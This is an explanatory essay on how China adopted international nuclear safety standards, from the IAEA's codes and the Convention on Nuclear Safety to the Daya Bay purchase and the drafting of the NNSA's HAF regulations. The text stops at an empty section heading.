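# China's adoption of international nuclear safety standards from Daya Bay onward

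## What are international nuclear safety standards, and what counts as adopting them?

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984 and set up a civil nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), the same year. The IAEA publishes safety standards for nuclear power and sends experts to review how countries apply them. Within a few years China had ordered two large French reactors for Daya Bay, near Hong Kong, and had based its first safety regulations for power plants on the IAEA's codes. China's nuclear fleet is now the world's second largest. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) counted 59 units in operation in China and 32 under construction.

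A country can write a safety standard into its regulations without following it at its reactors when a repair means losing a month's output. Telling whether it does both requires knowing what the standards contain and whom they bind. It helps to start with the accident that most of them exist to prevent.

### How a reactor fails

Nearly all of China's power reactors are pressurised water reactors, in which uranium fuel sits in thin metal tubes inside a steel vessel. Pumps drive water through the vessel at about 155 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at more than 300 °C. The hot water flows to steam generators, where it boils water in a separate circuit, and the steam turns the turbine.

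Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by dropping control rods into the core, but they cannot switch off the heat. The fragments that fission leaves behind go on decaying, and they give off what engineers call decay heat. A common approximation for it is

P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is full power, t is the time since shutdown in seconds, and T is how long the reactor had run before that. After a year's running, the core still gives off about 6 per cent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and 0.44 per cent after a day. That last figure sounds small. A reactor of the Daya Bay size produces about 2,900 megawatts of heat, however, so a day after shutdown it still gives off some 13 megawatts, enough to boil away about twenty tonnes of water an hour.

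If nobody replaces that water, its level drops below the top of the fuel. The zirconium alloy tubes overheat and react with the steam, which releases more heat and produces hydrogen, an explosive gas. Eventually the fuel melts and may burn through the vessel. This can happen if a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes, if the pumps lose electricity, or if the plant loses its "ultimate heat sink", the sea, river or air into which the heat finally goes. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let the coolant drain away. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted, but the containment, the thick building around the reactor, stayed intact.

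### Defence in depth

The standard way to guard against such accidents is to assume that any single protection will fail at some point and to place another behind it. The fullest short account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA. It describes four physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world: the fuel pellet, the metal tube, the cooling circuit and the containment. Five levels of equipment and procedure protect these barriers.

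A leak in the cooling circuit illustrates the five levels. Level 1 is the cautious design and sound workmanship meant to prevent the leak. At level 2, instruments detect the falling pressure, and control systems bring the plant back to normal or shut it down. If the pipe breaks outright, engineered safety systems at level 3, such as emergency pumps, flood the core with water. If these also fail, the staff turn to level 4, accident management, and use whatever still works to stop the core melting or to keep the containment closed. Level 5 is the off-site emergency response, including evacuation.

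All this depends on the levels being independent of one another. A flood or an earthquake can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it, so INSAG called for special precautions against such hazards. The panel also said that having several levels does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing. When a backup pump is broken and the grid is short of power, following that rule means losing output. Whether a manager follows it depends on the organisation and its oversight. INSAG took the 1986 Chernobyl disaster partly as proof that a plant needs an effective regulator and a safety culture, meaning habits and attitudes that put safety ahead of output. The IAEA's *Ensuring robust national nuclear safety systems* (2017) later extended the idea of layers from equipment to institutions.

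### Three levels of standard

The IAEA arranges its standards in three levels, and the problem of decay heat turns up at each of them in growing detail.

The Safety Fundamentals are the top level of the IAEA's safety standards. *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) sets out ten principles in about a dozen pages, written for ministers as much as for engineers. The principles are too general to design equipment from. Principle 8, for example, calls for "all practical efforts" to prevent accidents and limit their effects, chiefly through defence in depth.

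The Safety Requirements are the next level down and are written with the word "shall". The volume on power plant design is the IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*. Under its Requirement 4, a plant shall be able, in every condition, to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat from the fuel, and confine radioactive material. A more specific clause, summarised in course slides from Tokai University (2025), covers hazards worse than those the designers planned for. If the normal route for removing heat might fail in such a case, the plant must have a second heat sink or another way of getting heat to the first.

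The Safety Guides, written with "should", make up the lowest level. The IAEA's current guide on cooling, *Design of the Reactor Coolant System and Associated Systems* (2020), recommends that designers define a "design basis" for every structure, system and component. It lists thirteen things to specify, including the events the item has to cope with and the provisions against one cause disabling several systems at once. "Should" is firmer here than in ordinary speech, because a plant that departs from a guide is expected to have an equivalent measure in place.

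The IAEA also revises its standards. Its first guide on this subject, *Ultimate Heat Sink and Directly Associated Heat Transport Systems* (1981), belonged to the early NUSS series of codes and guides, from which China drew its first regulations. The IAEA merged that guide with one from 1986 to make *Design of the Reactor Coolant System and Associated Systems* (2004), which it replaced in 2020. A country that had copied the 1981 text faithfully but never updated it would now be two editions behind.

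### Whom the standards bind

Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the standards bind the agency in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. States can choose whether to adopt them for other activities. The poster by Colgan, Delattre and Pinak quotes the clause that lets the agency apply its standards to any of a state's nuclear activities "at the request of a State". An ordinary commercial power plant therefore falls under IAEA standards only once a national parliament, government or regulator writes them into domestic rules.

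Writing the IAEA's standards into national law takes more than translation. In many of its Requirements, the IAEA doesn't specify who is responsible, on the understanding that the appropriate body will act. A legislator who copies such a sentence word for word creates a duty without assigning it to anyone. The agency also lets each state decide how far new standards apply to plants built under old ones. This gives states a lot of discretion, because a reactor may run for forty years or more.

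The 2020 guide on cooling omits numerical design limits and engineering criteria because they vary from one reactor design to the next. Manufacturers find them in industrial codes such as Section III of the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), or the French RCC-M, which the French nuclear industry developed from the American model and its own manufacturing experience. These codes set permissible stresses, grades of steel, and rules for qualifying welders and inspecting welds. They become binding when a purchase contract requires them or a regulator makes them a condition of the licence, as the United States does with the ASME code. A country that imports reactors therefore tends to import the seller's code with them. Its components can be made to exacting rules because the seller works that way, even if the country's own law does not require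 it and its own inspectors could not have checked the welds.

### A treaty enforced by questions

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, to which China is a party, does bind states directly. Governments adopted it in June 1994, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it came into force in October 1996. According to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), the convention's obligations are based largely on the Safety Fundamentals of 1993.

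The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) places broad duties on its parties. Each must have national safety requirements, a licensing system, and inspection and enforcement, including the power to revoke a licence (Article 7). It must give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and keep the regulator's functions effectively separate from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (Article 8). Operators must report significant incidents to the regulator in good time (Article 19). The preamble describes a commitment to applying fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards", so joining does not bind a party to the IAEA's Requirements.

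The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which its drafters called an "incentive Convention", provides for no inspectors or penalties. When parties disagree about what it means, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting. Otherwise, the Convention relies on peer review. About every three years, each party submits a report on its own compliance, the others send written questions, and the parties meet in Vienna in small groups. Each group, which includes the country under review, agrees on its findings by consensus. The reviewers do not visit plants and depend on what each government tells them.

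The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers their April 2026 meeting, illustrates how this works in practice. The 98 parties submitted 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered, which suggests that most governments take the exercise seriously. However, thirteen parties filed no report, and eleven, including China, filed late. Only twelve national reports were public on the IAEA's website at the time of the meeting. The IAEA now posts the rest 90 days afterwards unless the country concerned objects, but the debates stay confidential. Some of those consulted for *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 study by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, were already concerned about limited public access, although the parties surveyed valued the duties to report and to maintain a strong regulator.

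Peer questioning can embarrass a government that cares about its standing among other regulators, but it has little effect on other governments. Russia's forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since 2022, and the UK government complained in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that Ukraine's authorities could not regulate the plant. The Convention provides no remedy beyond such statements.

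### Adoption on paper and in practice

If neither the standards nor the treaty can compel a state, each state largely chooses what to do with them. Sociologists and political scientists have long studied what happens to rules that organisations adopt voluntarily.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the sceptical view in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. When a structure interferes with daily work, organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The organisation keeps the approved department and forms, works as before, and avoids close inspection because it would expose the gap. In a nuclear plant, a decoupled rule might mean that a quality assurance office signs for welds after the pipe has gone into the wall.

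Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), described how the gap can close. A norm, in their sense, is a shared standard of proper behaviour. Its advocates first win over a few states. Once enough have joined, others follow in a cascade, often for the sake of reputation. In the last stage, internalisation, people conform out of habit and no longer argue about whether to do so. Finnemore and Sikkink attributed much of this last step to professional training, and nuclear engineers in different countries share textbooks and examinations. On their account, internalisation is hard to document, because people don't debate a norm they all accept, and they may be just as silent about one they all ignore.

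Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) examined Chinese behaviour in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, and distinguished three processes by which a newcomer comes to act like the other members. The first is mimicking, in which the newcomer copies the others' procedures to get by in an unfamiliar setting. The second is social influence, in which it conforms to gain approval or avoid shame. The third is persuasion, which changes what its officials want. Johnston found signs of all three, and argued that China had accepted some limits on its military power that threats and payments could not explain.

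All three processes could produce the same nuclear safety regulation, word for word, but the difference would show later. A regulator that was only mimicking others would have little reason to update the text once the novelty had passed. One moved by social influence would perform best when foreign experts were watching. Only persuaded officials would be likely to keep to the rule on a night shift with no one from the International Atomic Energy Agency present.

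*Formal adoption* means that a standard appears in a country's laws, regulations or pledges. *Internalisation* means that regulators and operators follow it as their own rule, even when it is costly and no outsider is checking. Formal adoption can lead to internalisation, since a written rule gives a conscientious inspector something to cite.

### Five tests

Research on norms suggests looking for points where adopting standards only on paper would lead to different behaviour from internalising them. The IAEA's principles identify those points in a nuclear programme. Together, the research and the principles give five tests.

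| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Binding text | A regulation with legal force states the duty, names who bears it, and changes when the IAEA revises the standard | The duty appears only in guides or speeches, or the text stays on an old edition |
| A regulator with power and staff | Refused or suspended licences; inspectors and budgets that grow with the fleet; superiors with no stake in output | Approvals that always meet the builder's schedule; reliance on experts from the companies under inspection |
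| Conduct at the plant | Inspectors find that staff follow procedures and have corrected earlier faults | The same violation recurs; records show checks that nobody made |
| Willingness to bear cost or delay | Shutdowns, refits or rejected components that no foreign seller or reviewer had demanded | Waivers when a deadline presses; repairs put off until an outsider insists |
| Disclosure of faults | Plants promptly report their own small errors, and the regulator publishes them | Faults come to light first through foreign partners, journalists or neighbouring governments |

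Some of these tests provide stronger evidence than others. A country that has internalised the standards would draft its regulations well, but so would one that only wants to look as if it has. Passing the first test therefore establishes formal adoption and very little more, though failing it would be strong evidence against adoption. Some delay in revising regulations is normal everywhere, so a late revision is weaker evidence against adoption than a missing one.

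The IAEA requires a nuclear regulator to be "effectively independent" of the licensee and of anyone else who might put undue pressure on it. Where the licensee is itself a branch of government, the state must keep that branch clearly separate from the regulator. This condition matters in China, where the state owns the companies that run the reactors. Cases in which the regulator refused a powerful company and the refusal stood are better evidence of independence than an organisation chart, but they are harder to find because a good regulator settles many disputes before they reach a formal refusal.

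A plant can run safely even if its operator has not internalised international standards. The owner has a financial interest in avoiding a meltdown at a reactor worth billions, and a foreign supplier may have written the operating procedures and trained the crew. How the plant is run after the foreign staff leave is therefore better evidence of internalisation than how it is run in its first years.

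Behaviour is therefore most informative when safety and output conflict, as with the broken backup pump, because when both favour the same action it reveals little about which one governs. Even in these cases, the audience matters. A government that halts construction in the weeks after a disaster abroad does so under international scrutiny, and Johnston's social influence would be enough to explain the halt. A costly repair in an ordinary year, reported only in a technical bulletin, is stronger evidence of internalisation.

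Disclosure is the easiest test to misread. A plant that reports many minor events may be less safe than its neighbours, or its staff may just be more honest, and an inspector should worry more about a plant that reports none than one that reports a dozen. The Convention obliges operators to tell the regulator about significant incidents, and obliges states to see that important experience is shared with other operators and with international bodies, but it does not oblige anyone to tell the public. A country could therefore meet those duties in full and still look closed to its own citizens. A more open country can also fail to get accurate reports to its regulator. Japan had a free press, free courts and detailed regulations, and had been a party to the Convention from the start. Yet in 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted that its staff had falsified inspection records at its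 reactors over many years, and the inspectors who relied on those records had not noticed.

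## Why did China join the IAEA and buy its first large reactors from France?

China had a large nuclear industry long before it had a nuclear power station. It began building that industry for weapons in the 1950s, using technology derived from the Soviet Union's, and by 1983 it could mine uranium, make fuel, run reactors and reprocess the spent fuel. In *Nuclear power development in China* (1987), Zhou Ping, a vice-minister of nuclear industry who sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors, counted 160 reactor-years of operating experience. But in the late 1970s China had no civil nuclear regulator and did not belong to the IAEA, and in April 1984 it still had no working nuclear power plant, according to the newspaper report *China imports gear for nuclear-power industry*.

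The case for nuclear power was mainly geographical. Four-fifths of China's proven coal lay in the north and only 2 per cent in the south. Industry was growing fastest along the coast, and the railways that carried coal there were overloaded. Chinese engineers were designing a 300-megawatt plant, later built at Qinshan in Zhejiang province, but China looked abroad for reactors three times that size.

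### Deng's two reactors

Chen and Li (2024), in *From Chooz to the Ling'ao NPP*, use Chinese, French and American archives to trace the French government's efforts to sell reactors to China back to a nuclear conference in Paris in April 1975. There the French offered their gas-cooled graphite reactor, a type that France's state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), had given up in 1969. The Chinese delegates did not take up the offer, but they went home with information on the pressurised water reactors that France was then building. In January 1978 Prime Minister Raymond Barre offered to sell China these as well, chiefly to reverse a decline in French trade with China. Seventeen Chinese experts then spent five weeks touring three reactors, seven factories and a research centre, and recommended buying two 900-megawatt units for a site at Jiangyin in Jiangsu province.

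France offered China a reactor based on American technology. Framatome, the French manufacturer, had held a licence from the American company Westinghouse since 1959, and until January 1981 it had to apply to Westinghouse before exporting. The US government could also object through COCOM, the committee in which Western allies vetted sales of sensitive technology to communist countries. American officials worried that China would use the technology for nuclear submarines and to make more plutonium. China refused to accept regular inspections of the plant or to let France take the spent fuel.

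Washington allowed the sale anyway, in return for a written Chinese promise to use the plants only for peaceful purposes. According to Chen and Li, it feared that a veto would push France to break with Westinghouse, and it wanted to appear friendly to China's modernisation. The French had also assured the Americans that this would be a "turnkey" project, in which they would hand over a finished plant and China would have less chance to acquire the sensitive parts of the technology.

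Deng Xiaoping, then emerging as China's paramount leader, met the French trade minister on 4 December 1978 and committed China to buying two reactors, according to Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service. France passed the written promise to Washington three days later. In all the bargaining that Chen and Li describe, the conditions of the sale concerned weapons and the security of nuclear material, not how safely China would run the reactors.

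### The money runs out

Commercial talks on the deal opened in January 1979 and had collapsed by the autumn. In a retrospective note in *Daya Bay nuclear power station project* (1987), a file from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, British officials who later negotiated over Daya Bay blamed a shortage of foreign currency. Chen and Li also cite China's economic retrenchment but add the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 as a second cause.

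Evidence from the time favours the British explanation. Multinational Monitor's *China Will Delay Development of Nuclear Power* (1981) draws on a leaked cable from the US embassy in Beijing. Dai Chuanzeng, deputy director of China's Atomic Energy Institute, had told American diplomats that Three Mile Island had no effect on Chinese opinion and that the obstacle was cost. Dai was hoping to buy American reactors, so he had some reason to play down an American accident. But Cheng Xuemin, chief engineer at the power ministry, also described a general shortage of capital, which had forced the government to replace large dams with smaller ones. The embassy concluded that China was "in no hurry" to develop nuclear power. Dai and Cheng both described a proposed plant in Guangdong, the province next to Hong Kong, as a low priority.

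### Hong Kong's electricity bills

Unlike the Jiangsu plan, however, the Guangdong plan had a customer with hard currency. China Light and Power (CLP), which supplied much of Hong Kong, faced demand growing by 14 to 18 per cent a year and had few sites left for new power stations. It had already begun talks on supplying surplus electricity to Shenzhen, across the border. Its chairman, Lord Kadoorie, and his manager, Bill Stones, wanted closer links with China as the end of Britain's lease on most of the colony approached. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, the British negotiators gave the two men most of the credit for getting the project started.

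China Light & Power and the Guangdong Power Company met in Guangzhou on 21 November 1979 and agreed to study a joint plant, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Guangdong nuclear power station project* (1981). The companies' *Feasibility Study Report on Joint Nuclear Power Development* estimated that two 900-megawatt units would cost US$1,857.5 million in 1980 prices. Inflation, interest during construction and the first load of fuel brought the total to US$4,068 million. The partners would put up 10 per cent themselves and borrow the rest.

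That was an enormous sum for China. Yicai Global describes it as more than the country's foreign exchange reserves at the time. The Standard's *Top marks for milestone power plant 30 years on* puts it at a third of the reserves, perhaps using the larger reserves of the mid-1980s. Jilong Pu, a former director of the plant, recalled officials asking what they would do if they could not repay the loans.

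Under the plan in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file from 1981, the joint company would repay its foreign loans within fifteen years by selling most of the electricity to Hong Kong for Hong Kong dollars. Chinese officials compared the scheme to borrowing money to buy chickens and selling the eggs to pay it back. Guangdong would own 60 per cent of the output and CLP 40 per cent. Guangdong would then resell between a third and a half of its share to CLP, so Hong Kong would take 60 to 70 per cent of the total. Guangdong could pay for the electricity it kept mostly in Chinese currency.

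In theory, the plan was viable only if Hong Kong got a good price, and the study forecast that the electricity would be cheaper than power from a new coal plant in the colony. While the American diplomats heard that the project had a low priority, Stones told British officials that retrenchment would not stop it, because it would earn its own foreign exchange, as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office noted. He had an interest in saying so, but he was right. In December 1982 China decided to build at Daya Bay and to send 70 per cent of the electricity to Hong Kong.

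The partners formed the Guangdong Nuclear Power Joint Venture Company in 1985. A Chinese state company holds 75 per cent and the CLP group 25 per cent, according to CLP's *Guangdong Daya Bay Nuclear Power Station*. The Hong Kong government guaranteed loans for CLP's investment.

### Why France won

Britain wanted a share of the work but could not build a pressurised water reactor. The General Electric Company (GEC), a British firm unrelated to the American General Electric, could make the "conventional island", which holds the turbines and generators. Britain needed Framatome or Westinghouse as a partner for the "nuclear island", which holds the reactor and its cooling system. The British policy note *Guangdong Nuclear Project* shows that the government kept both options open for a time. France would probably offer cheaper finance, but Westinghouse would leave more of the work to British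 firms. *Guangdong Nuclear Power Station*, another British paper, estimated that with Westinghouse they could get up to 60 per cent of the work on the nuclear island.

The French had been well ahead from the start. British officials judged them "almost certainly the preferred choice of the Chinese" in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Effect of nuclear exports to China on Hong Kong* (1980). The French had spent some 15 million francs on talks and had apparently offered a complete plant with finance. They would not impose safeguards that China found unacceptable, whereas the Americans probably would. Kadoorie also preferred the French. According to the catalogue entry for the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Guang Dong Nuclear Project*, a Downing Street record shows that his view won out over that of Walter Marshall, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, who argued for the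 Americans.

According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, the British negotiators gave several reasons in 1987 for Westinghouse's defeat. France had long been in dialogue with Chinese leaders and was by then free of the Westinghouse licence. Framatome was selling a reactor that France was still building at home, in a programme of 52 units, whereas Westinghouse had not built a station since Three Mile Island and American utilities had cancelled several orders. US law also restricted nuclear exports to China, and the US government could not promise to release the technology.

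The slowdown in France's home programme also helped. The CIA's *The Nuclear Reactor Industry* noted that French factories could make four or five reactor vessels a year, while the government was planning to cut new orders from 1984. France therefore badly needed foreign buyers, and it could show the Chinese a series of nearly identical working reactors.

Of these explanations, the export restriction probably did most to eliminate Westinghouse. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Guangdong nuclear power station project* (1982), some provincial officials still thought Westinghouse's technology more advanced than the French. Leaders in Beijing leaned towards an Anglo-French plant, but they were choosing when the US State Department would not authorise a sale. Framatome's licence mattered less than the British note implies, at least at first, since Washington had been ready to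 let Framatome sell in 1978 while the licence was still in force.

Britain won its share through what its own negotiators called a "monumental bluff", letting China and France believe that London might obstruct the project unless British firms got work. Chen and Li report that Margaret Thatcher's government even threatened that Hong Kong would not buy the electricity. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office note, Hong Kong actually wanted whatever was cheapest. To settle the diplomatic quarrel, China gave GEC the conventional island, the non-nuclear half of its first large nuclear plant, and accepted untried prototypes for the generator and the turbine's high-pressure cylinder.

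### Who did what at Daya Bay

France and Britain signed memoranda with China in the spring of 1983, and the commercial talks lasted more than two years. China had few negotiators. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, a main team of no more than twenty, with a handful of CLP staff, had to settle with three companies and two governments in Beijing in October and November 1985. The team dealt with Framatome first while GEC waited. The Chinese were also stubborn, and one British negotiator recalled in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Negotiating Techniques* (1987) that more than a year of talks had produced no more than one concession. In December, Vice-Premier Li Peng made a detour to Paris during a trip to Eastern Europe and closed the remaining gap on the French price. The parties signed the contracts in Beijing on 23 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl.

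Under the contracts, foreign companies made most of the technical decisions. Framatome supplied the nuclear island and GEC the conventional island. EDF, which had overall technical responsibility, designed the plant as a whole, wrote the equipment specifications, coordinated the suppliers and directed the start-up tests. British officials valued the French share at £600–700 million and the British share at £250 million.

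The reactor was Framatome's M310, an export version of the French 900-megawatt design, modelled on units 5 and 6 at Gravelines. Framatome raised its heat output from 2,785 to 2,905 megawatts to make it more competitive. The French safety authorities approved the altered design in March 1984, some months before China had a civil nuclear regulator to review it.

China had pressed to take part in the manufacturing. Framatome agreed in principle to joint production and to using Chinese industry as far as possible, but kept the right to reject work that did not meet its specifications. The two sides also planned to use the start-up as training, with EDF's people doing most of the work on the first unit and Chinese staff taking the main responsibility for the second.

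### Joining the IAEA

During these talks, China applied to join the IAEA. The agency's work on accident prevention is separate from its *safeguards*, a system of accounting and inspection meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In 1983 the foreign governments that sold reactors cared mostly about safeguards.

China applied to join the IAEA on 5 September 1983. In its letter, printed in the IAEA's *Application for Membership of the Agency* (1983), China promised to abide by the agency's Statute and carry out the duties of a member. The General Conference admitted China by acclamation on 11 October, and membership took effect on 1 January 1984. China has had a seat on the Board of Governors ever since, according to the IAEA's *China, People's Republic of*.

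Membership placed few restrictions on China. It had to contribute to the agency's budget, but the Statute required safeguards only on projects that the agency sponsored. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1984), China's delegate, Wang Shu, said on the day of admission that China would take the safeguards provisions into account in its future nuclear trade. He added that China still regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and would not accept what he called arbitrary and unilateral extensions of export controls. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) pointed out that Wang did not offer to open Chinese reactors to inspectors.

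IAEA membership mainly gave China contact with foreign specialists. The agency's safety codes were already available to non-members, and the planners of the Guangdong plant had been consulting them since about 1980. As a member, China could also get people to explain them. In 1985 its new regulator used IAEA money and foreign lecturers to run courses on subjects such as choosing plant sites with earthquakes and typhoons in mind, and invited 68 experts to China. In July of that year China also joined the agency's regional programme for research and training, as the IAEA's *The Text of a Regional Co-operative Agreement for Research, Development and Training* (1985) records.

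France agreed to sell China reactors in 1978 and again in 1980, while China was still outside the IAEA, so membership was not a condition of the French sale. The United States was a harder supplier to satisfy. *China* (1985), a classified CIA memorandum on nuclear exports, says China joined to limit the sharp criticism it had drawn by selling nuclear materials abroad without safeguards since 1981, and to improve its chances of getting American technology.

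The dates fit the second reason. The United States and China initialled a nuclear cooperation agreement on 30 April 1984, four months after China joined the IAEA, and signed it in July 1985, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Congress then attached conditions, so the agreement came too late to help Westinghouse at Daya Bay.

China made further concessions on inspections after joining the IAEA, although British officials had thought in 1980 that it was unlikely to accept any inspection of its nuclear installations. In July 1985 it accepted IAEA safeguards, including on-site inspections, on equipment from Japan, its first such agreement with a major supplier. That September it surprised the agency's annual conference by offering to place some civil plants under safeguards voluntarily, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants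 for Inspection*. Daya Bay was to be the first plant offered.

### Technology, reputation and safety

China's main motive was to acquire technology. In 1981 Dai wanted China to follow Japan, which had bought foreign reactors and know-how and then quickly learned to do without the sellers. In 1986 the minister of nuclear industry, Jiang Xinxiong, said that at this stage China was building plants to absorb advanced technology rather than to supply electricity (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Guangdong nuclear power station project at Daya Bay*, 1986). The sales plan supports his account, since Guangdong kept less than a third of Daya Bay's output even though it was chronically short of power. At first China gained less technology than it had hoped. Chen and Li conclude that the technology transferred at Daya Bay was "very limited" and that China mastered the design only through its next French-derived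 plant, Ling'ao.

Reputation mattered too, but the evidence suggests that it mattered largely because it helped trade. If China had mainly wanted recognition, it could have applied to join the IAEA much earlier. The agency's Board declared Beijing, rather than Taiwan, the only rightful representative of China in December 1971, but Beijing waited almost twelve years to apply. By then it was negotiating for foreign reactors, and its unsafeguarded nuclear exports had become an obstacle to buying American ones. Johnston's idea of social influence fits this only in part, because China also had a commercial reason to seek foreign approval.

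Concern for reactor safety is the hardest motive to find in the diplomatic record. Wang's speech to the IAEA covered coal, sovereignty, safeguards and Taiwan but did not mention accidents. Zhou praised the agency's safety codes and guides in 1987, but by then Chernobyl had made it difficult for any nuclear official to omit them.

The engineers had raised the subject of safety rules earlier. The Guangdong planners intended to rely mainly on IAEA recommendations and the rules of countries that already ran reactors like the ones they planned, partly to reassure people in Hong Kong. In 1981, when no supplier was demanding a code of safety regulations, Dai told the Americans that China must adopt one before it built any reactor. But by Zhou's account, the government began building Qinshan in June 1983, before China had a civil nuclear regulator or a safety code for power plants.

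## How did IAEA codes become Chinese regulations?

Chinese government departments began drafting nuclear safety regulations in 1982, before China had joined the IAEA or started building a nuclear power plant. In October 1984, the government created the NNSA as its civil nuclear regulator and put it in charge of coordinating the drafts. Until then, no single body had run the work. On 7 July 1986, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, the NNSA issued four regulations for nuclear power plants. They covered siting, design, operation and quality assurance, the checks and records meant to show that people did the work as specified.

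The final approval came ten weeks after Chernobyl, and the accident may have hurried it. The accident cannot have prompted the rules themselves, which had been in preparation for four years. The parties signed the main contracts for Daya Bay eleven weeks after the approval, so China had binding safety rules when it committed to buying a large plant, whereas work at Qinshan had begun without any.

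The drafters studied the rules of the United States, France, West Germany, Japan, Britain, Romania, Finland and Taiwan. Romania and Finland had small nuclear programmes, but both had bought reactors abroad and had to regulate foreign designs, as China was about to do.

The drafters turned to the IAEA for the technical requirements. Chinese officials said at the time that the requirements on siting, design, operation and quality assurance came directly from the agency's codes of practice and were as strict as the rules of the leading Western nuclear countries. This was a fair description of the written requirements, since those countries had helped write the IAEA's codes.

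The IAEA, however, had five codes. Its foreword to the 1988 edition, reprinted by the Dutch social affairs and environment ministries in *Nucleaire veiligheidsregels* (1989), lists the same four subjects and a fifth, governmental organisation, which covers how a state sets up its regulator. China left this subject out of the NNSA's four regulations and covered supervision and licensing in a separate regulation, which the State Council issued in October 1986. Adopting a code on governmental organisation can require a state to rearrange its ministries, while a technical code, such as one on emergency cooling, mostly creates work for engineers. The officials who said the technical rules came straight from the IAEA did not say the same of the institutional rules.

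### Five levels of rules

Chinese nuclear safety rules now have five levels: laws, State Council regulations, HAF regulations, HAD guides and technical standards. Suppose a plant wants to replace an emergency cooling pump with a different model. The Nuclear Safety Law of 2017 makes the operator fully responsible for the plant's safety. The State Council's regulation provides for the licences every plant needs to run. HAF 103, the operation code, sets general requirements for modifying a plant, and a 1994 annex sorts modifications into classes. A HAD guide can recommend a method for judging how much the change matters to safety. Technical standards specify the pump's grade of steel and how to test its welds.

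HAF numbers are grouped by subject. According to the *Examination Syllabus for Registered Nuclear Safety Engineers* (2024), numbers from HAF 101 cover power plants, those from HAF 201 cover research reactors, and so on up to HAF 801 for radioactive sources and X-ray machines. The numbers in older documents can mislead, because in 1991 the guides also had HAF numbers and the quality assurance rule, now HAF 003, was HAF 0400. The body of rules has grown so large that China's *Seventh National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2016) takes nine pages to list the laws, regulations and guides in force at the end of 2015.

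Laws, State Council regulations and HAFs bind the operator. HAD guides are recommendations, but an operator cannot simply ignore them. *Seismic Design and Verification of Nuclear Power Plants* (1996), issued by the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), is typical. It allows a designer to use other methods, but the designer must prove to the NNSA that the plant will still operate normally and that staff and the public will face no undue risk. This turns the IAEA's "should" into a rule about the burden of proof. An operator that follows the guide can cite it, while one that uses its own earthquake calculation must convince the regulator that the calculation is sound. The arrangement works only if the regulator has staff who can judge such calculations.

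China wrote the middle tier of this structure first. In July 1986 the four HAF regulations were in force, but the State Council had not yet approved its own regulation above them. The NNSA planned 47 guides below them and expected to issue about 15 that year. Drafters had also finished an atomic energy bill and were consulting on it, but in 2010 IAEA reviewers were still urging China to pass that law or one on nuclear safety. The NNSA regulated power plants for 31 years without a dedicated nuclear safety law.

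### Foreign codes for foreign reactors

Technical standards were the most urgent gap, because China had never built a large pressurised water reactor and had no tested industrial codes for one. The NNSA let an imported plant follow the codes then in use in the supplier's country, provided the plant also complied with China's safety regulations. Making Framatome rework its design to new Chinese standards would have taken years and given up the main advantage of buying a reactor that France had already built many times. A plant designed in China could follow Chinese codes if the NNSA approved them.

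The two sets of rules were less likely to conflict than one might expect, because the design code in the NNSA's *Safety Regulations for Nuclear Power Plant Design* (1991) states what a plant must achieve and leaves the means open. Its clause on the reactor vessel requires the highest quality in materials, design standards, ease of inspection and manufacture, but does not name a steel or a welding method. The French RCC-M code specifies both, so a French vessel could comply with the Chinese regulation without design changes.

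The drawback is that the seller's code then defines "highest quality". To guard against this, the 1991 text requires designers to assess whether each standard is applicable, adequate and authoritative, and to supplement or amend it where safety requires. The design code also calls for the regulator to recognise the engineering codes used as acceptance criteria. In principle, the NNSA therefore had to understand the French codes well enough to notice when they fell short, and then do the same for the codes of every other country that sold China a reactor. Under the 2024 syllabus, Chinese safety engineers are still expected to know the American ASME codes, the French RCC codes and Russian standards as well as China's own.

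### The design code, edition by edition

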